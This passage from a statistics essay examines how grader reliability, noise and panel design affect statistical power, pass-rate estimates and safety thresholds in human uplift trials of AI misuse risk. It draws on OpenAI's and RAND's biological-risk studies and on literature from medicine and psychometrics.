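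*Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power* (Zimmerman and Zumbo, 2015) shows the same thing with hypothetical tests. Two of the tests have reliabilities of 0.096 and 0.904 but equal power, because their observed scores have the same variance. The paper also reports simulations in which reliability was raised from 0.50 to 0.80. Power increased when this was done by reducing error, but decreased when it was done by spreading out the true scores.

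The 1/R rule still holds within each version of the example. Among the more varied participants, a one-point effect is a true d of only 0.33, so even perfect grading would require 142 participants per arm. Dividing by R = 0.8 raises that to 177. Grader disagreement adds only 35 participants per arm, and most of the total comes from the range of skill.

Statisticians disputed this relationship for a long time, beginning with studies that measure change. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, argued that a test of change has the most power when the difference scores have zero reliability. Suppose each participant does one task with AI and a comparable one without it, and AI adds exactly one point for everybody. The true gains don't vary, so the measured gains have zero reliability. Yet the average gain is easiest to detect in this case, because only noise obscures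 it.

*Understanding the role of subpopulations and reliability in between-group studies* (Wang and De Boeck, 2022) recounts the debate that followed. Fleiss objected in 1976 that people always differ in how much a treatment helps them, and that power is greatest when measurement error is zero. Nicewander and Price showed in 1978 that both sides were correct, because higher reliability raises power when it comes from lower error variance but reduces power when it comes from greater true variance. Zimmerman and Williams restated this resolution in 1986. Their later paper, *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*, adds that power is a function of reliability only if one of the two variances stays constant.

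*Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) warns against making too much of the paradox. It argues that even if the reliability of a difference score is unrelated to power, the reliabilities of the two scores that produce the difference are directly related to power. This matters for planning the grading because the participants and their task are usually settled by then, and any reduction in the graders' noise increases power.

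But Wang and De Boeck conclude that the paradox, a negative relationship between reliability and power, is a realistic possibility in practice. They reanalyzed two large sets of psychology replications, in which different laboratories used the same procedure and measure on different groups of people. The paradox could also arise if several organizations ran one uplift protocol with different recruits. The site with the highest ICC might have the best graders, or its ICC might be high only because it recruited both beginners and experts.

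Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* calls reliability the wrong way to think about data quality when comparing groups. This is good advice for judging graders, because their noise in rubric points does not depend on how varied the participants are. But uplift trials cannot ignore reliability, because researchers need R to estimate the true d from the observed d. A planner who knows both the ICC and the SD of residual disagreement can tell whether a trial's high reliability comes from close agreement between graders or large differences between participants.

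Recruiting participants with similar skills increases power. Mouton and colleagues suggest standardizing team skills in future studies, which would probably make their test more sensitive even though it would lower the graders' ICC. But a trial restricted to biology graduates would provide little evidence about novices. Researchers can keep a broad sample and still reduce the variance by testing participants' skill beforehand and adjusting for it. If the skill test has a correlation of 0.5 with the graded scores within each arm, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance, and the example trial needs about 53 participants per arm instead of 71.

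### Exaggeration among significant results

Low power also inflates the significant results that a small trial does produce, because only a large measured difference can reach significance.

By the normal approximation, repeated runs of the example trial with 25 participants per arm would give these results:

| | Perfect grading | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 65% | 38% |
| Smallest significant uplift, in points | 0.83 | 1.18 |
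| Average significant uplift, in points | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Average significant d | 0.83 | 0.75 |

When the grades have a reliability of 0.5, a trial that correctly measures the uplift as one point cannot reach significance. Trials that do reach significance overstate the uplift by 60% on average, compared with 24% under perfect grading. Reporting uplift in points avoids attenuation but not this exaggeration.

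The standardized results help settle an argument about *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, the 2017 essay by Loken and Gelman. Its abstract rejects the assumption that measurement error always reduces effect sizes. The assumption matters in practice because, as Bynum and colleagues note, attenuation has encouraged some researchers to treat their findings as lower bounds on the true effects.

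Critics attacked the essay's simulation, which appeared to show that, under some conditions, measurement error would increase the estimate in more than half of studies. Haslbeck, in *Deconstructing ‘Measurement error and the replication crisis’*, found the claim that error inflates effects in small samples implausible enough to ask for the code. Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) argues that the simulation confused measurement error with sampling error, the chance variation from testing a limited number of people. Gelman himself published a doctoral student's doubts about the code on his blog, in a post whose title raised the possibility of a mistake in the paper.

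In Retraction Watch's *Why traditional statistics are often “counterproductive to research the human sciences”* (2017), Gelman defines "noise" to include both sampling variability in small samples and measurement error from poor instruments. The example trial separates the two by keeping the sample at 25 per arm and changing only the grading.

The example supports the critics on the effect of grading alone. Noisy grading lowers the average d from 0.67 to 0.47 across all trials, and from 0.83 to 0.75 across the significant ones. But the warning against treating significant results as lower bounds also holds, because 0.75 is still above the true value of 0.67. An estimate has to be large to reach significance, and this selection raises the average by more than noisy grading lowers it. A researcher therefore can't assume that the true effect is larger than a significant estimate just because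 the grading was noisy.

The exaggeration grows quickly as power falls. Tanboga cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin (2014) in which significant results from a study with 6% power overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. If the true effect of LLM access had been 0.22 points in either direction, RAND's study would have had about 7% power. Any significant result would then have overstated the effect by a factor of at least 4.6, and about one in ten would have had the wrong sign.

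Evidence from medicine suggests that low power is common even in randomized trials. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analyzed 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and estimated a median power of 13% to detect the treatment's true effect. At that power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. Most trials aim for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that would matter to patients, but many treatments help less than their developers hoped, so van Zwet and colleagues do not blame the low power on careless planning.

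They also estimate that a result just below p = 0.05 typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7, and they propose shrinking such estimates toward zero. Applying their factor to an uplift trial would assume that the ratio of true effect to standard error is distributed the same way in uplift trials as in medical trials, and there is little reason to expect that. Shrinking the estimate is still sound for a reader who knows about an uplift result only because it was significant.

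An exaggerated estimate can also leave the next trial underpowered. Suppose a team runs the example trial with 25 participants per arm, obtains a significant d of 0.75 and uses it to plan a confirmatory trial with the same grading. The formula calls for 28 participants per arm. But the expected d is still 0.47, so the new trial has only about a 42% chance of detecting the real effect. The team can avoid relying on the inflated estimate by planning for the smallest uplift that would matter, with an SD from real grades.

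## Checking how grader noise changes pass rates

A developer may care more about how many submissions are good enough to be dangerous than about the average submission, so analysts choose a pass mark and compare the share of submissions in each arm that reach it. Random grading error biases these pass rates and can make the uplift look larger or smaller than it is, even though it does not bias the difference in mean scores.

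In the example trial, true scores average 5 without AI and 6 with it, with an SD of 1.5 in each arm. A pass mark of 8 is therefore 2 SDs above the control mean and 1.33 SDs above the AI arm's mean. If true scores are normally distributed, 2.3% of control plans and 9.1% of AI-assisted plans would pass on their true scores. At a reliability of 0.5, graded scores have an SD of 2.12, which puts the pass mark only 1.41 and 0.94 SDs above the two means, respectively, so many more plans reach it. The table also shows a pass mark of 5.5, halfway between the means.

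| Pass mark | Scores | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | True | 2.3% | 9.1% | 6.8 points | 4.0 |
| 8 | Graded, R = 0.5 | 7.9% | 17.3% | 9.4 points | 2.2 |
| 5.5 | True | 36.9% | 63.1% | 26.1 points | 1.7 |
| 5.5 | Graded, R = 0.5 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 18.6 points | 1.5 |

Grader noise moves each arm's pass rate toward 50%. When most plans are below the pass mark, noise causes more undeserved passes than undeserved fails, and the reverse is true when most are above it.

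Grader noise can shrink or enlarge the difference in pass rates between the arms, depending on the pass mark. For a small uplift, this difference is roughly the uplift in points multiplied by the height of the score distribution at the pass mark. Noise flattens the distribution, lowering its middle and raising its tails, so it shrinks the difference when the pass mark is near the arms' means and enlarges it when the pass mark is far from them. In the example trial, the effect reverses at a pass mark of about 7.3.

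Grader noise always lowers the ratio of pass rates toward 1 if scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is above both means, as is usual on a hard misuse task. It could therefore make the uplift in the same trial look smaller when reported as a ratio but larger when reported as a difference.

These figures treat scores as continuous. If graders round to whole numbers, a score of 8 or more means an unrounded score of at least 7.5. The true pass rates are then 4.8% and 15.9%, and the graded pass rates are 11.9% and 24.0%. Grader noise still lowers the ratio and raises the difference, but the difference rises only from 11.1 to 12.0 percentage points.

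Grader severity also affects uplift in pass rates more than uplift in mean scores. If one grader scores every submission in the example a point too low, 3.0% of control plans and 7.9% of AI-assisted plans reach 8. If the grader scores every submission a point too high, 17.3% and 31.9% do. The uplift in mean scores is one point in both cases, but the difference in pass rates is 4.9 percentage points with the harsh grader and 14.6 with the lenient one.

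### Sensitivity and specificity

Pass/fail errors are often described with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of submissions deserving a pass that get one, and specificity is the share deserving a fail that get one. If a proportion p of an arm deserves to pass, then

observed pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

When both error rates are the same in the two arms, subtracting one arm's pass rate from the other's gives

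observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose 10% of control plans and 30% of AI-assisted plans include a required step, and graders check for it with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The observed rates are then 17% and 31%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, or 0.7 times its true size, and the ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.8.

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applies the same reasoning to medical trials that count a patient as a responder if their score passes a cut-off. It shows that imperfect sensitivity alone leaves the ratio of response rates between arms unbiased, because both arms lose the same fraction of their responders. Imperfect specificity biases the ratio toward 1. Specificity therefore matters more when passes are rare, because with so many failing plans,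 even a low false-pass rate can produce more false passes than real ones.

The formula cannot explain the example trial with a pass mark of 8. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is never more than 1, so the formula never enlarges a difference, yet noise increased this one from 6.8 points to 9.4. The reason is that the error rates differ between the arms:

| Pass mark of 8, R = 0.5 | Control arm | AI arm |
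|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64% | 66% |
| Specificity | 93% | 88% |
| Share of passes that are deserved | 18% | 35% |

Graders are equally noisy in both arms, but more plans pass by mistake in the AI arm. That arm has more plans that deserve a 7 or 7.5, which a small error is enough to pass, while the control arm has more plans that deserve a 4, which rarely pass by mistake.

Epidemiologists have written about this problem since at least 1991, when a paper by Flegal and colleagues showed that misclassification of an exposure can depend on disease even when the errors in measuring that exposure do not (cited in Rosenman, Friedberg and Baiocchi, 2021, *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics*). *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that people close to a category boundary are the most likely to be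 misclassified. The mechanism is the same in an uplift trial, although the noise there is in outcomes rather than in exposures such as diet. A simulation in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* is closer to the grading case because it added the same kind of random error to test results from infected and uninfected individuals. The shares misclassified appeared to differ between the two groups, although the simulation recorded only net changes in each category.

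Grader noise can increase the difference in pass rates. Suppose the pass mark is 8 and AI access improves a participant's plan from a true score of 6 to 7. Both versions should fail, so this participant adds nothing to the true difference. But a noisy grader would pass the first version about 9% of the time and the second about 25% of the time, so the participant adds 16 percentage points to the expected difference. Another participant improves from 7.3 to 8.3, which should turn a fail into a pass. With noise, the chance of a pass rises only from 32% to 58%, so this participant adds 26 points instead of 100. When the pass mark is high, there are enough participants like the first to more than make up for the points lost from those like the second.

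Rosenman and colleagues instead model misreporting in trials where participants report their own yes-or-no outcomes. Each participant has a fixed tendency to tell the truth, underreport or overreport. They calculate the sample size needed in the worst case for an assumed level of misreporting. Their model deliberately excludes errors that depend on the trial arm, so it does not cover cases where graders are more likely to pass a plan by mistake because AI has improved it.

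### Correcting a pass rate

Dividing the observed difference by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is meant to correct for grader error, but it can move the estimate further from the true difference. In the example trial, the rates measured on control submissions give a divisor of 0.64 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.57. Dividing the observed 9.4 points by 0.57 gives 16.5, while the true difference is 6.8. With a pass mark of 5.5, the divisor is 0.50 in both arms, and the correction turns an observed 18.6 points into 37, while the true difference is 26.

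Cappelleri and Chambers's two analyses of a sildenafil trial show how much such corrections depend on their inputs. In one, 48% of men taking the drug and 14% of those taking a placebo scored above the cut-off. They corrected these rates to 43% and 2%, using a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88 from an earlier validation study. The correction raised the difference between the rates from 0.34 to 0.41 and their ratio from 3.5 to 18.8.

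The other analysis, with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.73, estimated 116.5 true responders among 112 men. Cappelleri and Chambers then raised the sensitivity to 0.76, the closest value that avoided this impossible estimate, and got a corrected odds ratio of 1,413, compared with 4.6 before correction. They suggest repeating the analysis with a range of plausible error rates, including rates that differ between the arms. Since both outcomes came from applying a cutoff to a questionnaire score, different rates in the two arms would be the natural starting point.

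A better method uses the scores before they are converted to pass or fail. *A distributional approach to obtain adjusted comparisons of proportions of a population* (Sauzet, Breckenkamp and colleagues, 2016) estimates the share of each group beyond a cut-off from the group's mean and standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution. This is more precise than counting the cases beyond the cut-off because it uses the full scores. In the paper's data on about 6,000 births, the difference between smokers and non-smokers in the share of babies who were small for their gestational age had a standard error of 0.010 with this method and 0.014 with logistic regression on the counts.

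The estimates still have misclassification bias if the SD comes from noisy scores, although Sauzet and colleagues describe them as free of it while saying that the issue needs more investigation. In the example trial, means of 5 and 6 with an SD of 2.12 reproduce the inflated pass rates of 7.9% and 17.3%. The analyst must first multiply the observed SD by √R, which gives 1.5 and recovers the true rates of 2.3% and 9.1%.

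The result is sensitive to the estimate of R. If the true reliability is 0.5, a pilot estimate of 0.3 gives corrected rates of 0.5% and 4.3%, while an estimate of 0.7 gives 4.5% and 13.0%. The corrected ratio therefore falls from 8.7 to 2.9 between these two estimates, even if the means and the observed SD are exactly right. The method also assumes that the upper tail is normal, and 25 submissions per arm are too few to verify this.

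### OpenAI's threshold of 8 out of 10

OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 as its threshold for increased concern. In principle, only a 10 indicated successful execution of a step, but OpenAI also considered scores close to 10 worrying. For each task, it compared how many people in each arm scored at least 8, using Barnard's exact test, which compares two proportions without relying on a large sample. It also added up each person's passes across the five tasks and compared the totals between arms using a t-test and a Mann–Whitney test.

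More people reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant. OpenAI got similar results with a threshold of 7. It described the effect sizes for the total number of passes as moderately large at both thresholds.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that these results were more worrying than OpenAI suggested. On the formulation task, four of 25 experts with the model reached the threshold, compared with one of 25 without it, and he read this as showing that experts with the model were four times more likely to succeed. But a score of 8 is not success by OpenAI's definition, and only five answers reached it. The ratio's approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 33, and the usual version of Barnard's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.12. If another grader had raised one control answer from 7 to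 8, the ratio would have fallen to 2.

Marcus also noted that experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold more often on all five tasks, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to get slightly stronger experts, it could lead on every task, so the five results are weaker evidence than five independent coin tosses would be.

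He was right to object that the threshold itself was arbitrary and threw away information. If OpenAI's experts had matched the example trial, with 25 people per arm and a reliability of 0.5, a one-sided Barnard's test at 0.05 would have detected the uplift a little over 20% of the time. A one-sided t-test on the original scores would have had about 50% power. Perfect grading would have raised the power of the t-test to about 75%, but it would barely have helped Barnard's test because so few people deserved to pass. The lack of significance at the threshold therefore adds little to what the mean scores already showed.

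Without an agreement figure, a reader cannot tell how many of the five passing answers on the formulation task deserved their 8. In the example trial with 25 plans per arm, two control plans and about four AI-assisted plans would pass on average, but only about 0.4 and 1.5 of those passes, respectively, would be deserved. With near-perfect grading, almost all passes would be deserved. A reader also cannot tell whether noise widened or narrowed the gap between the arms, since that depends on how far the pass mark was from typical scores.

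How strictly one expert graded also affected every count. Under OpenAI's rubric, grading a single early step more strictly could have moved an answer below the passing mark.

OpenAI says its appendix includes raw data. A reader with each participant's final scores could recalculate the pass rates at every threshold and see how many answers were just above or below 8. If many were at 7 or 8, the pass rates would depend heavily on small grading errors. To estimate how large those errors were, a reader would also need independent scores from a second grader.

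### Averaging scores or counting votes

When several graders score each submission, researchers can either average the scores and apply the pass mark to the average, or apply it to each grader's score and count the votes. The table compares these methods for the example trial, with a pass mark of 8 and three graders who make independent errors.

| Method | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio |
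|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 2.3% | 9.1% | 6.8 points | 4.0 |
| One grader | 7.9% | 17.3% | 9.4 points | 2.2 |
| Majority of three | 4.8% | 13.4% | 8.6 points | 2.8 |
| Average of three | 4.2% | 12.4% | 8.2 points | 3.0 |
| All three must pass it | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 3.7 |

Averaging is more accurate than a majority vote because it uses the size of each score, whereas a vote can treat a 7.9 the same as a 2. If grading errors are normally distributed, a majority vote of three graders is only slightly more accurate than the average of two, so a trial that counts votes gains little from its third grader.

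The unanimous rule gives a ratio close to the true one, but only because it removes most of the deserved passes along with the undeserved ones. The difference it measures, in percentage points, is less than half the true difference. A panel that adopts the rule to avoid false passes would underestimate how many participants produced a plan good enough to cause concern.

Averaging can let one grader's gross mistake change the result. A plan with scores of 9, 9 and 3 passes by majority but fails on its average of 7. The majority vote is right if the 3 came from a misread sentence, but the average is right if it came from the only grader who noticed a fatal flaw. Researchers should look into such cases before unblinding the arms and keep the original scores, so readers can see how much the choice of method matters.

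Neither averaging the three graders' scores nor taking a vote corrects for harshness that all three share. If they all grade a point too low, the pass mark is effectively 9 under either method.

### Safety rules based on a pass rate

A developer might decide in advance to add safeguards if at least 15% of participants with AI access reach the pass mark. The true rate in the example trial is 9.1%, so the result should not trigger the rule. But with 25 participants in the AI arm, four passes would trigger it.

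| Grading | Expected pass rate | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.1% | 19% |
| Average of three graders | 12.4% | 38% |
| Majority of three graders | 13.4% | 44% |
| One grader | 17.3% | 65% |

Under perfect grading, the 19% chance of a false alarm comes from the luck of who takes part, and it would fall below 1% with 200 participants in the AI arm. But with one noisy grader, the same increase in sample size would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 83%, because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong pass rate.

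Noise can have the opposite effect when the developer bases the rule on a ratio. If the rule requires safeguards when AI access at least triples the pass rate, they are needed here because the true ratio is 4.0. But a large trial with one grader per plan would measure a ratio of about 2.2, so the developer would miss the danger. If the rule instead required safeguards for an increase of at least 8 percentage points, the developer would apply them when the true increase was below the threshold, because the trial would measure an increase of 9.4 points rather than the true 6.8.

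A harsh grader can also cause misses under the 15% rule. Suppose a more capable model raises the mean true score to 7, so that 25% of participants deserve to pass. With perfect grading and 25 people in the arm, the rule would miss this 9% of the time. With a single grader who has the example's usual noise, it would miss this only about 2% of the time, because random error inflates the pass rate. If that grader is also a point too harsh, the expected pass rate is 17% and the rule would miss this 35% of the time.

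Noisy grading is a poor way to address OpenAI's concern about false negatives, because it raises the alarm rate for harmless models as well as dangerous ones. With one grader, an arm of 25 people using only the internet would trigger the 15% rule 13% of the time, compared with well under 1% under perfect grading. A developer who wants more caution can instead lower the trigger to 10%, which has a known effect on both false positives and false negatives.

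The rule also needs to specify the grading method. If the developer tests one model with a single grader per plan and its successor with the average of three, the expected pass rate in the AI arm falls from 17.3% to 12.4% even if the two models are equally helpful. Under the 15% rule, the successor would probably not need safeguards that its predecessor had needed.

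## Deciding how many graders to use and what each should score

A team that wants more power can recruit more participants or have more experts score each submission. Extra graders help because their independent errors partly cancel. If k graders each make a residual error with variance σₑ², the sum of the errors has variance kσₑ². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides the variance by k², which leaves σₑ²/k. When every grader scores every submission, the reliability of the average is therefore

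Rₖ = σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²/k)

Dividing the top and bottom by σₜ² + σₑ² gives the Spearman–Brown formula in terms of a single grader's reliability, R:

Rₖ = R / (R + (1 − R)/k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

In the example trial, R is 0.5, and perfect grading would require 36 participants per arm for 80% power. Dividing the unrounded figure of 35.3 by Rₖ gives these requirements:

| Graders per submission | Reliability of the average | Participants per arm | Total gradings |
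|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 71 | 142 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 53 | 212 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 48 | 288 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 45 | 360 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 40 | 640 |

Adding a second grader reduces the number of participants needed per arm by 18, and adding a third reduces it by another five. Going from four graders to eight reduces it by only five more and adds 280 gradings.

A trial needs more graders when the reliability of a single grader (R) is lower. To reach a panel reliability of 0.8, it needs two graders if R is 0.7, four if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.3. When R is low, clarifying the rubric or training the graders may be cheaper than hiring more of them.

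### The cheapest number of graders

Suppose each participant costs P and each grading costs G. A trial with k graders per submission spends P + kG on each participant. The number of participants it needs is proportional to 1/Rₖ, which equals 1 + (1 − R)/(kR), so the total cost is proportional to

(P + kG) × (1 + (1 − R)/(kR))

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on k. One, kG, rises with each extra grader, and the other, P(1 − R)/(kR), falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

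k = √[((1 − R)/R) × (P/G)]

With R = 0.5 and participants who cost ten times as much as a grading, k is √10, or about 3. If one grading costs one unit, the example trial would cost 1,562 units with one grader per submission, 1,272 with two, 1,248 with three, 1,260 with four and 1,440 with eight. Using a single grader wastes about a fifth of the budget, but the totals for two, three and four graders differ by only about 2%.

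This flat minimum is useful because planners rarely know R well. A team that chose three graders would spend 5% more than necessary if the true reliability were 0.3, where five graders are cheapest, and 2% more if it were 0.7, where two are cheapest.

The cost ratio varies much more between trials. The median expert in OpenAI's study took about three hours to finish all five tasks. If reading one person's five answers takes an hour and everyone's time costs the same, the ratio is 3 and the rule gives 1.7 graders at a reliability of 0.5. In the RAND study, a team could spend 240 hours on one plan. If a grader needs three hours per plan, the ratio is 80 and the rule gives about nine graders at the same reliability. Recruiting and vetting participants for hazardous work also costs money, which raises the ratio and the number of graders in both cases.

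Statisticians have derived similar rules for studies that measure how well graders agree. *Issues of Cost and Efficiency in the Design of Reliability Studies* (Shoukri, Asyali and Walter) works out how many subjects and repeated measurements estimate an ICC most precisely. *Sample size and optimal designs for reliability studies* (Walter, Eliasziw and Donner) finds that two or three observations per subject minimize the total number of observations when reliability is about 0.4 or higher. An uplift trial may need a different number of observations per subject, because its participants cost much more than its gradings.

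### When hazard limits the number of participants

The cost rule assumes that the team can recruit as many people as the calculation requires. OpenAI stopped at 100 participants because of information hazards, cost and time. Once the number of participants is fixed, extra graders can no longer replace them, and the only question is how much power each grader adds. With 25 participants per arm, the example trial has this power:

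| Graders per submission | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 8 | 60% |
| Unlimited | 65% |

Two or three graders are well worth using here, but no panel could raise power above 65%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between participants. A team in this position can gain more power by adjusting for a skill test taken beforehand, or by choosing one primary outcome.

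Graders also read hazardous material, so a limit on exposure should include them. For 80% power, the example trial exposes 143 people, counting both participants and graders, with one grader, 99 with three and 88 with eight. Larger panels don't reduce the total further. But these people aren't equally exposed. A participant sees their own task and whatever they find, while a grader in a crossed trial sees every plan, including the best ones. If the graders are biosecurity specialists who already know the material, having three of them read every plan may be safer than recruiting the 46 extra novices needed with only one grader.

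### More ratings or more submissions

Researchers who evaluate AI models face a similar choice between collecting more labels per item and labeling more items, and recent findings appear to conflict. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies how well a few people's labels predict a whole panel's. A second label on the same item added less than the first in all three data sets where this was tested. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from the same year that found extra labels per item were often more valuable than extra items.

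Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers want to estimate. Several of the measures used by Pandita and colleagues compare a model's output with the whole distribution of human opinion on each item, and a single rating can't show how opinion is distributed. An uplift trial usually compares two means, so if submissions were free and only gradings cost money, one grading per submission would always be best. With 144 gradings, the example trial would have 81% power if it graded 72 submissions per arm once each, but 52% if it graded 24 per arm three times each.

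In an annotation project, a comment or chat log may cost less than its label, but each submission in an uplift trial takes hours of a vetted participant's time. Advice to prefer more items therefore does not transfer to misuse trials, even though the mathematics is the same.

Pandita and colleagues also found that treating repeated judgments by the same people as independent made the evidence look stronger than it was, and this result does transfer. They simulated comparisons between two models using data in which 123 raters had all judged the same 350 conversations. A comparison based on 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.045 when they resampled whole raters, so that each person's habits carried over from one conversation to the next. The p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each conversation, as if nobody had judged more than one.

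### Dividing submissions among graders

How much a grader's scoring habits harm an uplift trial depends on which submissions they score. Suppose severity varies across graders with an SD of one point, so two graders' average scores for the same submissions often differ by a point or more.

A crossed design cancels severity, but the workload is heavy. With 72 participants per arm, each grader has to read 144 plans.

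A trial can get the same protection with less reading by balancing each grader's workload between the arms. Eight graders might each score nine submissions from the AI arm and nine from the control arm, with only one grader per submission. Someone who does not grade must prepare the batches so that the graders remain blind. The analysts should also compare the arms within each grader, for example by including the grader as a factor in the model. An ordinary t-test would treat differences in grader severity as variation between submissions, which would reduce power in this trial from 81% to about 75%.

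If each submission goes to a randomly chosen grader without balancing across arms, one arm will get more than its share of harsh graders by chance, so differences in grader severity will add noise to the comparison. With a large pool of graders, the example trial would need 87 participants per arm instead of 71.

Using separate graders for each arm is far worse. With one grader per arm, the difference in their severity is added to the measured uplift. This difference has an SD of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points, which is larger than the one-point uplift the trial is designed to detect, and recruiting more participants does not reduce it.

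| Design | SD of measured uplift, 72 per arm | SD with unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, each scoring everything | 0.31 | 0 |
| Eight graders with balanced workloads | 0.35 | 0 |
| Random grader for each submission, large pool | 0.39 | 0 |
| One grader for each arm | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The last design also invalidates the significance test, because the scores can't distinguish differences in grader severity from uplift. If AI access had no effect, a standard test with 72 participants per arm would still give a significant difference about 63% of the time. If the true uplift were one point, even a trial with unlimited participants would have a 24% chance of showing that AI made the plans worse. Adding graders helps slowly, and each arm would need 200 graders of its own to bring the SD from severity down to 0.1 points.

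A developer that reuses old data could end up with a different panel scoring each arm. For example, it might test a new model and compare the results with control submissions that another panel scored a year earlier. The safe approach is to have the current panel score the old control submissions again, mixed in with the new ones. This keeps differences in severity between the panels from biasing the comparison, but participants still weren't randomized between the two arms.

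### When graders measure different amounts of uplift

Balanced and crossed designs remove the effect of grader severity on measured uplift only if each grader is equally harsh on both arms. If one biologist gives more credit than another for the thorough lists of materials that a chatbot helps people write, that biologist will measure more uplift from the same submissions.

To include this, let grader j measure an uplift of δ + uⱼ, where δ is the average over an unlimited panel and uⱼ is the grader's own deviation, with variance σᵤ². Suppose there are n submissions per arm, m graders score each one, and J graders in total have workloads balanced across the arms. The variance of the measured uplift is then

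Var = 2(σₜ² + σₑ²/m)/n + σᵤ²/J

In a crossed trial, m and J are the same number. The first part shrinks as the team recruits more participants, but the second shrinks only as the team adds graders.

If each arm has g graders of its own, each submission gets one score, and sⱼ now means a grader's average severity across the two arms, the variance is

Var = 2(σₜ² + σₑ²)/n + 2(σₛ² + σᵤ²/4)/g

Suppose two graders score all the submissions in the example trial. One measures an uplift of 1.5 points and the other 0.5, which puts them one SD above and below the average if σᵤ is 0.5. The planner, unaware of this variation, has recruited 53 participants per arm for 80% power. The variance is

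2(2.25 + 2.25/2)/53 + 0.25/2 = 0.127 + 0.125 = 0.252

Differences in how graders view AI-assisted work account for half the variance of the uplift estimate. The standard error is 0.50 points instead of the 0.36 the planner expected, and power is at most 51%.

| Participants per arm | Graders scoring everything | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 106 | 2 | 0.43 | 63% |
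| 53 | 4 | 0.41 | 68% |
| 53 | 8 | 0.36 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.35 | 81% |

Doubling the number of graders improves the trial more than doubling the number of participants, and using eight graders improves it almost as much as having an unlimited number of participants would.

These powers assume that the analysts know σᵤ. If they ignore it and run an ordinary test on the averaged scores, the false-positive rate with two graders and 53 participants per arm rises from 5% to 16%. If they estimate it from the two graders' results, they have only one difference to work with. A t-test on two numbers is significant only if their average is at least 12.7 standard errors from zero, so it would almost never detect an effect. A trial needs more than two expert graders if its conclusion is meant to hold for experts in general.

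The team can add graders without paying for more gradings. With 72 participants per arm, one score per submission and the same σᵤ of 0.5, the trial has 37% power if one grader scores everything and 72% power if eight graders have balanced workloads. Both arrangements use 144 gradings. The extra expense is recruiting and training seven more people.

One expert produced OpenAI's scores and a second only confirmed them, so the study measured uplift largely as one person sees it. If the uplift that different experts would find had an SD (σᵤ) of 0.5 points on the study's accuracy scale, about 95% of comparable experts would find an uplift within one point of the average. A p-value computed from one set of scores doesn't include that uncertainty. The true σᵤ could be much smaller, but estimating it would require independent scores from other experts.

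### Errors that graders share

The Spearman–Brown formula relies on independent errors. If two graders' errors on the same submission have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of an average of k graders is

σₑ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding graders does not reduce the first term. A panel of k graders is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. If the correlation ρ is 0.25, three graders are worth two independent ones, eight are worth 2.9, and the limit is four.

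| Graders per submission | Participants per arm, independent errors | Participants per arm, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 53 | 58 |
| 3 | 48 | 53 |
| 4 | 45 | 51 |
| 8 | 40 | 48 |

Researchers cannot estimate ρ from agreement data, because a mistake that all the graders make looks like a real difference between submissions. In this example, the consistency ICC of a single grader would be 0.625, although only half the variance in scores comes from differences in quality. The cost rule still works with the inflated figure. It gives √((0.375/0.625) × 10), or 2.4 graders, which is correct because adding graders reduces only the independent part of the error. But a reader who relied on 0.625 would overestimate how closely the scores track the quality of the plans.

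Medical researchers have studied the same problem in trials where a committee decides whether a patient has had a heart attack or a relapse. In *Outcome assessment for clinical trials*, Walter, Cook and colleagues (1997) asked how many adjudicators such a trial needs, using a lung cancer trial in which up to five people judged outcomes independently. In *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) used simulations to answer the question. Each simulated trial had 1,000 patients and would have had 80% power if every outcome were assessed correctly. Each assessor misjudged 20% of patients, and a majority vote decided each patient's outcome.

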